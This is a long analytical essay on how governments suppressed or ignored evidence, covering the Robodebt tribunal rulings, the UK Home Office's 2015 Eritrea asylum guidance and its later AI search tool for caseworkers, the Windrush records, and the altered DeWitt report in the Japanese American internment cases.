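Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the Human Services branch that handled reviews and appeals, told the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* reports that she said it was "not possible" for her branch of 400 people to read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

She was right that one manager could not read them all, and the branch had other work, including the internal reviews. The relevant rulings were also hard to find afterwards because the department had not labelled Robodebt cases. When the Royal Commission wanted a list, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously identical fortnightly earnings, which Carney says took a great deal of time.

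Sharing 13,000 rulings a year among 400 people would give each person about 33. If skimming one took half an hour, skimming all of them would take 6,500 hours, the work of about four full-time staff. Nobody had to read them all, though. Carney estimates that Robodebt cases were about 1% of the tribunal's first-tier social security work. If the 13,000 rulings are that first-tier work, roughly 130 a year concerned Robodebt, or two or three a week. The department was a party to each of these cases and would have had to know the result to correct the debt.

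Staff also appear to have been counting tribunal cases. An internal email in the same exhibit list as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Table of AAT1 Decisions relating to the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) has the subject line "A third 'Set Aside' OCI case at AAT1 Level (now there's a fourth!)". OCI, or Online Compliance Intervention, was the scheme's official name, and "set aside" means that the tribunal had overturned the decision. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the department told a Senate inquiry in 2017 that 106 people had asked the tribunal to review an OCI decision by 28 February.

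Bundy's own evidence weakens the argument further. She had not read the 2014 legal advice either, although it was a single piece of advice and she agreed that whether averaging was lawful was central to her job. She said it had been "an extremely busy time" and she had assumed "these things had been resolved".

That assumption is more revealing than the 13,000. An official who thinks somebody else has settled the legal question has no reason to look for a ruling that reopens it, even if there are only a few to search.

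### What ended the scheme, and who answered for it

In 2018 Carney, who had left the tribunal, published a journal article on the scheme. According to The Canberra Times, the article and another adverse tribunal ruling led Social Services to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. The firm's draft advice of August 2018 found that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

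The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, reached a similar view in September 2019. On 27 November, five years after the first legal advice, the Federal Court declared in a case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

Robodebt had by then produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, by Carney's figures. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, including refunds of $746 million to about 381,000 people. In June 2026 the court approved a further $475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

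Earlier disclosure could have spared many of the people harmed. Most were targeted after early 2017, when the scheme's probable illegality had become apparent, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response*. The scheme raised an average of about 15,000 debts a month. At that rate, it would have raised nearly 200,000 during the 13-month delay between the Clayton Utz draft and the Solicitor-General's advice, though the actual rate varied.

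Publishing the rulings might not have been enough to stop the scheme. Ministers had defended it through months of hostile press coverage in 2017, and it continued for more than a year after Carney's article. A published second-tier ruling would have been harder to dismiss than a newspaper story, and claimants could have quoted it in their own cases. But Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing significant first-tier rulings and attaching legal advice to new policy proposals.

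It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. Investigators found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. They cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

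They investigated the Cabinet proposal, the dealings with the Ombudsman and a consultancy in 2017, and the handling of legal concerns in 2018, but not the failure to appeal. Officials could keep the tribunal rulings out of sight without lying or destroying documents, just by letting each appeal deadline pass.

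## UK asylum guidance on Eritrea and the AI tool that now searches such guidance

In 2015, most of the evidence against the UK Home Office's position on Eritrea was public, including United Nations reports, tribunal rulings and a Foreign Office assessment, whereas almost nobody outside the Australian government could read the tribunal rulings against Robodebt. Home Office officials still rewrote their guidance around a single Danish report, and caseworkers refused asylum to about 1,200 Eritreans in roughly six months. Caseworkers now use an AI tool to search this kind of guidance.

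### How a country note affects a claim

A refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. A caseworker interviews the claimant, decides whether to believe the account, and then judges whether a person with that history would be in danger on return. Few caseworkers know the country at first hand, so they rely on a country note to judge the danger.

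Home Office staff write the notes. Each note contains policy on how to treat common kinds of claim, and evidence, mostly extracts from reports by governments, researchers and human rights groups. Separate teams handled policy and evidence until the Home Office merged them in 2008. John Campbell, an anthropologist at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London, argues in *Review of UK Home Office Country Information and Guidance* (2015) that the merger blurred the line between evidence and policy.

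One sentence in a guidance note can decide hundreds of asylum claims. For example, if the policy is that people who left a country illegally would be in danger if they returned, a caseworker who believes that a claimant left illegally has little else to decide.

Judges who hear appeals against refusals take the notes into account, but they give more weight to country guidance, rulings in which the Upper Tribunal has examined conditions in a country at length. Later judges must follow these rulings unless credible fresh evidence justifies a departure. Two of them, MA (2007) and MO (2011), covered Eritrea. Under both, a person of draft age who had left illegally was likely, with few exceptions, to face persecution or serious harm on return.

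### The March 2015 notes

Eritrea conscripts men and women into national service with no fixed end, and most people of draft age cannot get permission to leave. The Home Office's February 2014 guidance agreed with the tribunal and, according to Human Rights Watch's *Letter to the UK Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration* (2015), cited the UN's special investigator on Eritrea, the US State Department, several human rights groups and two leading tribunal rulings. On 13 March 2015 the Home Office published two new notes that reversed the earlier guidance's main conclusions.

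| Question | February 2014 | March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the government see people who evade service or desert? | As political opponents, whom it is likely to persecute | Not as traitors or political opponents |
| What happens on return to people who left illegally? | Arrest without charge, detention and torture | No harm, if they have paid a tax on income earned abroad and signed a letter of apology |
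| How bad is national service? | It may involve indefinite forced labour and other abuse | It generally lasts 18 months to four years, and not every conscript is at risk of mistreatment |

The most important legal change concerned whether Eritrea treated deserters as political opponents. Many countries punish people who avoid military service, and that punishment alone does not make someone a refugee. Eritrean deserters had a refugee claim because their government treated desertion as political opposition. Once the Home Office decided that it no longer did, caseworkers had a reason to refuse the claim even if they believed the applicant's whole account.

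The new notes conflicted with MO. The Home Office wrote that MO dated from 2011 and that more recent information was now available from inside Eritrea, "notably" a report by the Danish Immigration Service. It therefore concluded that Eritreans who had left illegally were "no longer considered per se to be at risk of harm". Campbell reads this as an attempt to instruct judges to set aside the case law.

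The argument is reasonable in form, because countries change and a four-year-old ruling can be out of date, but it depends entirely on the quality of the newer evidence. Human Rights Watch found that the only new evidence behind all three changes was the Danish report and two statements by Eritrean officials that they would limit service to 18 months.

### What had already happened to the Danish report

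Danish officials interviewed people in London, Ethiopia and Eritrea during 2014. On 25 November they published a 15-page main text with about 60 pages of interview notes attached. The Danish Immigration Service announced that illegal exit and national service would no longer be enough to qualify for protection.

One of the main sources was Gaim Kibreab, a professor in London who studies Eritrean national service. According to a Danish press release, which the Upper Tribunal (2016) summarised in a later appeal, Kibreab at first thanked the officials for a well-written and informative report. Three days after publication he objected to it, and in early December he publicly dissociated himself from it, saying that the officials had ignored many facts and "hand-picked a few that fit the conclusion".

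On 9 December two of the report's researchers, who later resigned, said publicly that their superiors had seemed set on a conclusion from the start. The same day the Danish service announced that it expected to keep recognising Eritrean deserters and draft evaders as refugees in many cases. It then reissued the report with Kibreab's contributions crossed out, but did not withdraw it. The Home Office adopted the policy in March 2015, three months after Denmark had largely dropped it.

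The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, compared the Danish report with the interview notes and found several statements that it could not trace to what people had said. It also found that the report's main text used a statement by Kibreab three times, that he knew of a few deserters who had visited Eritrea and left again safely, but each time omitted his next sentence in the notes: "These are invariably people who have been naturalised in their countries of asylum."

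Someone who returns to Eritrea with a foreign passport can expect some protection from the country that issued it, but a failed asylum seeker returns as an Eritrean citizen who has asked a foreign government for protection from his own. Human Rights Watch complained that the British note on illegal exit, like the Danish report, did not distinguish between these two groups. The interview notes attached to the Danish report included this caveat, and any official who had read them could have restored it.

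The other sources were anonymous. The British note on national service cited Danish interviews with four Western embassies, a UN agency, an international organisation, a regional charity and an unnamed intellectual. Norway's country information service warned in March 2015 that the foreign community in the Eritrean capital was small and that its members often passed on opinions and sometimes speculation. If the diplomats had heard the same rumours from one another, the note had far fewer than eight independent sources, and counting all eight would exaggerate the evidence, as counting Curveball's reports did.

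### What the reviewers found missing

The Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, an expert panel, reviews Home Office notes for the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. In its May 2015 review, the group criticised the Eritrea notes, and the Home Office refused to accept its recommendations, according to the Refugee Council, a charity.

When the Home Office reissued the notes that September, they still relied heavily on the Danish report, although more recent evidence was available. In June a UN Commission of Inquiry had reported on interviews with 550 Eritreans outside the country. It found that the authorities regarded people who left unlawfully as traitors and, with few exceptions, detained and tortured those they caught and those who returned. The US State Department published similar findings the same month. Britain's Foreign Office had written in January that Eritrea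 had made "no visible progress on key human rights concerns".

The advisory group commissioned Campbell to review the September versions, and he reported in November that they did not mention evidence that the army was now conscripting children, people in their seventies and Orthodox clergy. On conditions in the army, the guidance stated vaguely that "some sources" reported variation, although the UN commission had published detailed testimony. Conscription had been indefinite since 2002, but the guidance quoted the 1995 national service law at length, including its age limits and exemptions, without making clear that the government no longer followed it.

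The two notes came to nearly 110 pages. A caseworker who read every page would have felt well informed but would have seen little of the evidence the tribunal had relied on.

Campbell recommended that the Home Office delete every reference to the Danish report and rewrite both notes. Deleting the references would have removed a bad source, but caseworkers would not have known why the guidance had changed and then changed back. Keeping the report and printing the criticisms beside it would have been more useful to them.

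### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office told the advisory group that it had followed common standards for country information and that the Danish report was a "good example" of transparent and robust method. When Campbell's review came out, the Home Office rejected most of his recommendations and questioned his impartiality. A spokesperson told the journalist Philip Kleinfeld that all such guidance came from "a careful and objective assessment" of a range of sources, and that caseworkers considered every application on its merits.

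Campbell has an interest, since he often appears as an expert witness in Eritrean and Ethiopian asylum cases. But most of his criticisms concern what the notes cite and leave out, which anyone can check. The statement about individual merits is also weaker than it sounds, because a caseworker can consider an application carefully and still refuse it if the guidance is that the Eritrean government does not regard people like the applicant as opponents.

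The Upper Tribunal's *MST and Others* (2016) fairly sets out a better argument for the Danish mission, which was trying to fill a real gap in the evidence. Eritrea kept out UN investigators and independent human rights groups, so nearly everything outsiders knew came from people who had left. Those people are also a selected group. Someone who found national service bearable, or who went back unharmed, is less likely to be in a camp or a European city giving an interview to the UN. Tanja Müller, an academic who criticised what she saw as a powerful human rights lobby, thought visitors to Eritrea would not recognise the lobby's account of the country.

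But they filled it with diplomats and officials who could not visit the detention centres. They interviewed no victims or witnesses, and no one whom a European government had deported to Eritrea. The Home Office could have cited both kinds of evidence and explained what each was likely to miss.

Campbell told the Refugee Council that the only possible explanation was that the Home Office wanted to stop Eritreans from getting asylum. That motive is plausible, because Eritreans were among the largest groups claiming asylum. Another possible explanation is that officials believed Eritrea was improving, welcomed a report that agreed with them, and attributed the criticism to campaigners.

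### Refusals and appeals

The effect on decisions was immediate. The Home Office granted 84% of Eritrean claims in 2014 and 44% in 2015, according to Kleinfeld's *Deported to persecution*. *Politics before protection*, by the campaign group Right to Remain, gives a smaller fall, from 85% to 60%. The figures may differ because they cover different months.

Kleinfeld also obtained figures for March to September 2015, released under the Freedom of Information Act. The Home Office refused 1,179 Eritreans, of whom 1,006 appealed. Of the 118 appeals that had progressed by then, judges allowed 106 (90%) and rejected nine. Excluding the three with neither result, judges allowed 92%.

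Other sources put the success rate at 80% to 87%. The Refugee Council gave 86% in 2016, and Kibreab (2017) gives 87% for the period before the tribunal's new ruling in October 2016. The Home Office's *Asylum* (2016), a written answer to a parliamentary question, is the most useful source because its official annual figures include earlier years.

| Year | Eritrean appeals decided | Allowed | Share allowed |
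|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 76 | 27 | 36% |
| 2014 | 114 | 50 | 44% |
| 2015 | 562 | 452 | 80% |

The 2015 total includes appeals against refusals from before the March notes, which probably explains why 80% is lower than the other figures. Judges decided 448 more appeals in 2015 than in 2014 and allowed 402 more. If the other appeals went much as they had in 2014, judges allowed about 90% of the extra ones.

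A department that refuses more people for good reasons would ordinarily lose a similar or smaller share of appeals. Here refusals rose and the share of appeals the department lost nearly doubled. This is strong evidence against the notes, although it relies on the judgement of tribunals that already had MO to follow.

One appeal shows how much depended on the notes. On 24 March 2015, eleven days after the notes came out, the Home Office refused the asylum claim of a man born in 1989, whom the tribunal calls T M. Officials did not believe he was a deserter, but they accepted that he had left illegally, which under MO was enough for his claim to succeed. They refused it because they thought Eritrea had changed.

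The first judge found no "credible fresh evidence" that would let her depart from MO and allowed his appeal. The Home Office appealed, arguing that the Danes had amended their report but not retracted it. In April 2016 the Upper Tribunal accepted that the judge had confused a Danish press release with a newspaper article about it, but upheld her decision because so much other material undermined the report. The Home Office did put its case to a higher tribunal, which the Australian department never did with Robodebt.

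Wrong refusals still harmed people who later won their appeals. Kleinfeld describes a 31-year-old man who waited six months for his appeal, unable to work and living on £36.95 a week. Another 173 people did not appeal. If their claims had been as strong as those of the people who did, roughly 140 to 155 would have won, though people with weak claims may be less likely to appeal. Kleinfeld also reports that the Home Office forcibly removed 17 people to Eritrea.

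### The tribunal's ruling in MST

The Upper Tribunal heard evidence on Eritrea over seven days in June 2016. UNHCR took part, and Kibreab was an expert witness. The tribunal's ruling of 7 October, MST and Others, replaced both earlier country guidance cases.

The judges rejected the main conclusions of the March 2015 notes. They found that national service was still indefinite and that people of or near draft age whom the government would see as evaders or deserters faced a real risk of persecution or serious harm. Paying the tax and signing the letter did not end the risk. Even a returner who escaped detention would probably have to go back into national service, which was likely to amount to inhuman treatment or forced labour. The judges thought such persecution was highly likely to be for imputed political opinion, which restored the legal ground that the notes had removed.

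They disagreed with the Home Office's critics on some points. They found that round-ups of suspected evaders, shootings at the border and reprisals against relatives had become significantly less likely. They also found that failed asylum seekers were not at risk simply for having claimed asylum, and that people liable only for the part-time militia were probably safe. Some of the improvement the Danes had reported was therefore real, but it did not justify the refusals.

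The tribunal settled the matter almost 19 months after the March 2015 notes. In its current note, *CPIN Eritrea National service illegal exit and return*, the Home Office accepts that the Eritrean government regards refusing service or claiming asylum as disloyalty or treason. The note links to MST.

### Asylum Policy Search and its pilot

Caseworkers can now put questions about a country to Asylum Policy Search, a chat tool that finds passages in Home Office documents and writes a summary. It searches only the department's country notes and its researchers' answers to earlier requests for country information. The Home Office developed the tool with Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). Open Rights Group campaigns on digital rights and is the tool's most persistent critic.

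The Home Office piloted the tool between October and December 2024 and reported the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Fifty caseworkers used the tool and logged 270 cases, while a comparison group of 30 worked without it and logged 214. Users spent on average 37 minutes less per case on country research, with about 12 minutes saved before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

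The saving is plausible, since searching a 69-page note takes time, but the participants recorded their own times. The comparison group logged about seven cases per person, while the tool's users logged about five. People may have logged their work unevenly, so this need not contradict the saving, but it is a reason not to treat 37 minutes as precise. The evaluators warned that the pilot was small and that they had chosen units for availability, not because they were typical.

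Afterwards, 39 of the 50 users answered a survey. About 31 of them (79%) were confident that the tool's information accurately represented the note, and about two were not. Just over half would have kept using the tool, and three-quarters thought the Home Office could improve it, for example by adding more sources.

The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions from both groups with Calibre, its system for scoring casework, and found similar quality. This was a useful check that the tool did no obvious damage, but it is only partly reassuring because quality was already poor. John Tuckett, the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that only 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%.

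The same evaluation covers a second tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, which summarises interviews with claimants. Specialists read all its pilot summaries and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Critics and newspapers often quote that figure when writing about both tools, but it applies only to the interview summaries. The Home Office has published users' opinions of Asylum Policy Search but no error rate for it.

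### Fidelity to a note and balance of a note

The pilot asked users whether answers matched their sources, but it did not test whether those sources gave a fair share of the relevant evidence on each side. An answer could therefore have scored perfectly and still misled users. The accuracy score for GOV.UK Chat has the same limit because it is measured against published guidance.

If Asylum Policy Search had existed in April 2015 and a caseworker had asked it whether Eritreans who left illegally were at risk, a faithful answer would have been that they were not, provided they had paid the tax and signed the letter. The answer would have cited the right page, and a caseworker who checked would have found the same statement there. Most users would probably have reported, correctly, that the answer matched the note. Judges would then have overturned most of the resulting refusals.

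The Home Office designed the tool so that caseworkers still have to open the full note before deciding. This protects them from a bad summary but not from a bad note. The Electronic Immigration Network, an information service for immigration lawyers, reported in 2026 that outside experts had reviewed the notes on Afghanistan and Colombia for the inspectorate. Such reviews check whether notes are balanced, and the pilot could not replace them.

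Appeal results also help show whether a note is balanced, because judges hear evidence that the note leaves out. They were the clearest warning about the Eritrea guidance. Tuckett found that, after changing computer systems, the Home Office could no longer give its decision-making units data on how their appeals had ended. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Until then, a caseworker who relied on a one-sided note could have kept refusing claims without learning that judges were reversing the decisions.

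Many of the people using the tool are also new. Between April 2024 and May 2025, caseworkers left at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months. Of the 252 who answered an inspectorate survey in summer 2025, 84% thought senior managers put quantity before quality. A new caseworker with a target to meet probably would not notice that a note had dropped a familiar source, though an experienced one might.

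### The dispute in 2026

All the decision-making units had Asylum Policy Search by July 2025. In the inspectorate's survey, which closed that August, 95 of 252 caseworkers said they had used it. Asked whether the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, 72 agreed and 21 disagreed, but this question covered every AI tool. The inspectors wrote that the "effectiveness and reliability" of Asylum Policy Search "were varied", but did not elaborate.

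In January 2026 Open Rights Group made the criticism closest to the problem of balance, arguing that the tool produces summaries of summaries because the notes already condense other people's reports and have known limitations. In March it published *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which it had commissioned from barristers. EIN reported the barristers' view that using the tools might breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality law, but no court has ruled on this.

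In April, MPs asked the Home Office for error rates. *Asylum*, a written answer by the minister Alex Norris (2026), gave the 9% for interview summaries but no figure for Asylum Policy Search. In another answer that month, Norris wrote that the tool finds and summarises notes "to provide the policy basis for decisions". It can therefore influence a decision even if a person makes it. On 28 April, Norris wrote that expert testing of the tool was continuing with the Country Policy and Information Team, and that caseworkers could report errors to a dedicated inbox.

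That team writes the country notes, so its members are the best people to catch an answer that misquotes one. But they are among the least likely to notice that a note has left something out, because they decided what to include. Caseworkers can use the inbox to report an answer that contradicts the note in front of them, but they are unlikely to report that a note omits a UN study they have never heard of.

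In June, Alsherif and Deen (2026) objected in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and the School of Oriental and African Studies, that the tools write new text and can therefore leave out facts that matter. They added that nobody requires caseworkers to check the output against the original source. The Home Office says caseworkers need to open the full note, but opening it is not the same as comparing it with the summary. Alsherif and Deen asked for the advisory group that had criticised the Eritrea notes to examine AI summaries of country information. This would be sensible if the group also kept reviewing the notes.

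Open Rights Group published a longer investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, on 12 October. It found that the Home Office had no quality control for the text that Asylum Policy Search generates and no plans for an independent audit, and it called on the department to suspend both tools. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed in August that testing of Asylum Policy Search had stopped. Four months earlier, Norris had said it was continuing.

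The investigation also reports a higher failure rate, 22% of 203 summaries sampled after rollout, but this again concerns the interview tool. The group calculated that monthly asylum decisions were about 42% lower since April 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. This is weak evidence against the time savings in the pilot, because the queue had also shrunk, leaving fewer claims to decide.

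The Home Office could use its own files to answer some of the criticism. According to *Asylum*, another of its written answers from 2026, it logs every question that caseworkers put to Asylum Policy Search and can audit the log. Outside experts could take a sample of those questions and compare the tool's answers with the notes, and then with evidence the notes do not cite. The department does not tell claimants about the tools, so they and their lawyers may not know to ask for such a check.

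The tools may face an outside inspection. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a WIRED report that the Chief Inspector's office had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year. The office would not confirm what it was considering. The Home Office replied that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

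OpenAI, whose GPT-4 models both tools use, told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January. If this includes the version behind Asylum Policy Search, the Home Office will have to move the tool to another model, and caseworkers will be using a different system from the one tested in the 2024 pilot.

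## When the absence of a record is treated as evidence

In 2015 Home Office caseworkers refused Eritreans asylum because of information in a country note. In the same period, the department was refusing to recognise the right of people who had lived in Britain since childhood to stay there, because it had no record of them. Finding no record can be strong evidence that something never happened, or no evidence at all, and the result looks the same to the searcher either way.

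### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds nothing counts as evidence only if it would probably have found something had there been something to find. To measure this, divide the chance of finding no record if the event happened by the chance of finding none if it did not:

L = P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen)

Multiplying the earlier odds by L gives the new odds. An L far below 1 means the empty search is strong evidence against the event, and an L of 1 means it is no evidence either way.

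Suppose 100 people say that they arrived in Britain lawfully many years ago, and other evidence suggests that 80 did and 20 did not. The files hold 95% of lawful arrivals and nobody else. A caseworker who searches for all 100 finds files for 76 of the 80 lawful arrivals. The other 24 searches find nothing, and only four of those are for lawful arrivals. An empty search therefore cuts the probability that a person arrived lawfully from 80% to about 17%. The formula gives the same answer. The initial odds are 4 to 1 and L is 0.05 / 1, so the new odds are 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, or 1 to 5.

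Now suppose somebody destroyed the files before the search. All 100 searches come back empty and 80 of the people are lawful arrivals, so L is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. A caseworker who has not heard about the destruction will still think the probability is 17%.

| Share of lawful arrivals on file | Probability of lawful arrival after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 95% | 17% |
| 50% | 67% |
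| 5% | 79% |
| None | 80% |

The first column is the pass rate from the earlier formula, which must be calculated for people like the claimant. Files that include records for 95% of adults may include records for very few of the children who travelled on a parent's passport.

If people have looked properly for something that would probably have left traces, finding none should make them less confident that it exists, though perhaps only slightly. In June 2002, Donald Rumsfeld told reporters asking about Iraq's weapons that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that this popular saying is usually false.

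He also describes when the saying holds. Someone who has not looked for evidence learns nothing from not having any. A searcher also has to consider everything else they know. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, a bear has probably not visited. But if a friend staying in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, the lack of tracks is not evidence either way.

### Landing cards and the Windrush generation

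About 600,000 people moved to Britain from Commonwealth countries between the end of the Second World War and 1973. They are known as the Windrush generation, after a ship that brought several hundred people from the Caribbean in 1948. The Immigration Act 1971 let those who had settled by the start of 1973 stay permanently. *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020), the report of an independent inquiry set up by the Home Office, found that the government gave these people no documents to show their status and kept no records of it.

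For decades it hardly mattered that nobody had written down some people's right to live in Britain. Then successive governments made employers, landlords and hospitals check immigration status, and people who had worked in the country for 40 years had to prove they had that right.

Some of them once had landing cards. The Guardian's *Home Office destroyed Windrush landing cards, says ex-staffer* (2018) reports an anonymous former employee's account. He said that cards from the 1950s and 1960s were kept in the basement of a Croydon office block, and that senior officers would check them when they could find no other trace of a person's arrival. The Home Office destroyed the cards in October 2010, when staff were moving out of the building. Staff had warned managers that the cards were often the last record of when someone had arrived. He had suggested scanning them, but was told there was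 no money.

Requests from Caribbean-born people grew from about 2013. According to him, staff replied with a standard letter saying they had searched and could find "no trace of you in our files". The letter was true, but it did not mention that the department had thrown some of the records away.

The Home Office replied that it had disposed of the cards to comply with data protection rules, and that they gave a date of entry but no reliable evidence of continuing residence or immigration status. It said it accepted other documents, such as tax records and utility bills. Civil Service World's *Fury over revelation that Home Office destroyed thousands of Windrush landing cards* quotes a spokesperson who called it "misleading and inaccurate" to suggest that officials would have used the cards in immigration cases. The former employee said that officials had used them, and had destroyed them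 for lack of space. Theresa May, who was home secretary in October 2010, later said that officials had made the decision in 2009, under the previous government, according to PoliticsHome's *Decision to destroy Windrush landing documents taken under Labour insists Theresa May*.

The point about residence is partly right. A card from 1966 does not show that its owner was still in Britain in 1973 or stayed afterwards, and long absences could end the right to return. Williams describes Vernon, a former boxer who had lived in Britain since he was six. He spent just over two years in Jamaica visiting his son, unknowingly lost his right to return, and was stranded there for 13 years. But a card would have established when someone arrived, and a caseworker could have added school or tax records to cover the years after that.

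The Home Office's reply also makes the "no trace" letters harder to defend, because a caseworker could learn nothing from failing to find a card if finding one would not have given them useful information.

A later answer to Parliament weakens the case that the destruction did great harm. Nokes (2018), in *Immigration*, wrote as immigration minister that the government never generally required Commonwealth citizens to fill in landing cards under the 1962 immigration law. Most people from independent Commonwealth countries did not need one until the 1971 Act took effect, and officers had completed only "a very small number" before that. The cards may have been very useful for the few people who had them, but if they covered 5% of arrivals, then even before the destruction, finding no card would have lowered the probability in the example only from 80% to 79%.

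The Home Office could also say that it drew no conclusion from its empty files. A court ruled in 1974 that people had to prove they were settled in Britain on 1 January 1973, so someone without papers could fail even if the caseworker partly believed them. But a burden of proof also needs a standard of proof, and if that standard is "more likely than not", someone who is still 80% likely to have been settled then meets it.

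The department's 2006 instruction, which Williams reprints, was close to that standard. It told staff that people without conclusive documents could still count as settled if other evidence was "reasonably persuasive", for example if they had married and raised a family in Britain before 1973. It also told staff never to treat them as overstayers without a chief caseworker's permission. But Williams found that staff sometimes asked for evidence for every year of residence, and in some cases for more than one document a year.

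Ms C, one of the people in the review, applied in June 2013 and said she had been in Britain for more than 41 years. The Home Office refused her for lack of evidence, and did so again in 2014 and 2015. When a council asked about her in 2015, the Home Office replied that there was no evidence she had any status, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) suspended her pension credit. In May 2018 the Home Office accepted her claim within the month. Her evidence included records from DWP and the tax authority going back to 1971. Other parts of the government had therefore held evidence of her residence all along, so the Home Office's search of its own files was a poor guide to what records the government had.

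Another applicant, Gloria, had come from St Kitts at the age of ten and spent seven years trying to establish her identity. A taskforce that the Home Office set up in 2018 settled her case within an hour and asked for no more documents. Her history had not changed, so the faster decision must have come from how much proof officials wanted.

Nobody knows how many people the Home Office wrongly treated in this way. BBC News' *Windrush scandal* reports that the department reviewed 11,800 Caribbean cases and found 164 people whom it had removed or detained although they might have lived in Britain since before 1973. A committee of MPs criticised it for leaving out up to 160,000 cases from other Commonwealth countries. The lack of known victims in those files is not evidence that there were none, because nobody has opened them, as in Stephens's case of the person who never looked. The department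 had reason to expect more victims. According to UK Parliament's account of the committee's inquiry, it had identified about 500,000 settled migrants in 2014 who would find it harder to prove their status.

### The report that the War Department burned

In February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans on the West Coast. Warren was a leading California official who later became governor and chief justice. When somebody pointed out that there had been no sabotage, he called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he thought saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, uses the testimony as an example of a mistake about probability. The absence of sabotage could support Warren's suspicion only if saboteurs were more likely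 than loyal people to do nothing. Loyal people would commit no sabotage, so its absence should have lowered his suspicion or, at most, left it unchanged.

That spring General John DeWitt, who commanded the western states, ordered a curfew for everyone of Japanese ancestry in the coastal zones, including citizens, and then ordered them to leave. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, broke the curfew and refused to report for removal. Fred Korematsu stayed in an area of California that the orders barred him from. Courts convicted both men, who were American citizens whose loyalty nobody questioned. The Supreme Court upheld Hirabayashi's curfew conviction unanimously in June 1943 and Korematsu's conviction over dissents in 1944.

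In 1943 the government told the court that there had been no time to determine who was loyal. But in a printed report that he sent to Washington that April, DeWitt had written that nobody could separate the loyal from the disloyal, and added, "It was not that there was insufficient time". Judges would defer to a general on whether there was time, but if the difficulty was telling loyal people from disloyal ones, they could reply that courts make such judgments every day.

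Voorhees (1986), in *Hirabayashi v. United States*, traces what happened next through the War Department's own messages. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, objected to the report, and the department proposed 55 changes. DeWitt first replied that he would not alter it "in any respect whatsoever", then gave way. The new version replaced the sentence about time with "Their loyalties were unknown, and time was of the essence." On 9 May, the day before the Supreme Court heard the case, an officer passed on DeWitt's instruction to call in every copy sent to the War Department and destroy the department's records of having received them. The writer of a 29 June memo certified having watched the proofs, drafts and memorandums burn.

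McCloy seems to have believed the reason he put in the official record. In January 1943 he had told DeWitt by telephone that the army moved people because it "couldn't sort them out immediately". But the law had left the decision to DeWitt, and the record now contained a reason that was not DeWitt's.

The Justice Department's lawyers never received the first version. Edward Ennis, who ran the unit preparing the government's brief, asked for the report and got a few selected pages. He did have another record that hurt the government's case, by Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer and expert on Japanese intelligence, who had concluded that officials could judge people's loyalty individually and quickly. Ennis warned his superior that keeping this from the court "might approximate the suppression of evidence", but the brief did not mention it.

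In Korematsu's case the following year, the justices had DeWitt's revised report. Its claims about illegal radio transmitters and shore-to-ship signals contradicted what the Federal Communications Commission and the FBI had found. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote saying that these claims conflicted with information in the department's possession. A revision changed "information" to "views", and the printed brief did not mention the conflict.

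The justices could reasonably have taken the lack of a warning as evidence. They placed special trust in the Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases before them, so they would have expected him to report any serious conflict among the agencies. In terms of the formula, they had reason to think silence was very unlikely if contrary reports existed. But officials had removed the warning, like the friend in the cabin who removes the tracks.

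One copy of DeWitt's first version survived in the National Archives. Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for a federal commission on the wartime removals, noticed it on an archivist's desk late in 1982 and saw that its wording differed from the published report. Until then, a historian who looked for another version and found none would naturally have concluded that only one existed.

Both men went back to court in 1983. Patel (1984), in *Korematsu v. U.S.*, set aside Korematsu's conviction mainly because of the weakened footnote and the naval, FBI and communications information that the government had withheld. She wrote that the court "had before it a selective record". She did not rely on the surviving copy, but it was decisive in Hirabayashi's case. Because of it, Voorhees set aside Hirabayashi's conviction for failing to report, though he left the curfew conviction in place. Schroeder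 (1987), in *Hirabayashi v. U.S.*, overturned the curfew conviction too.

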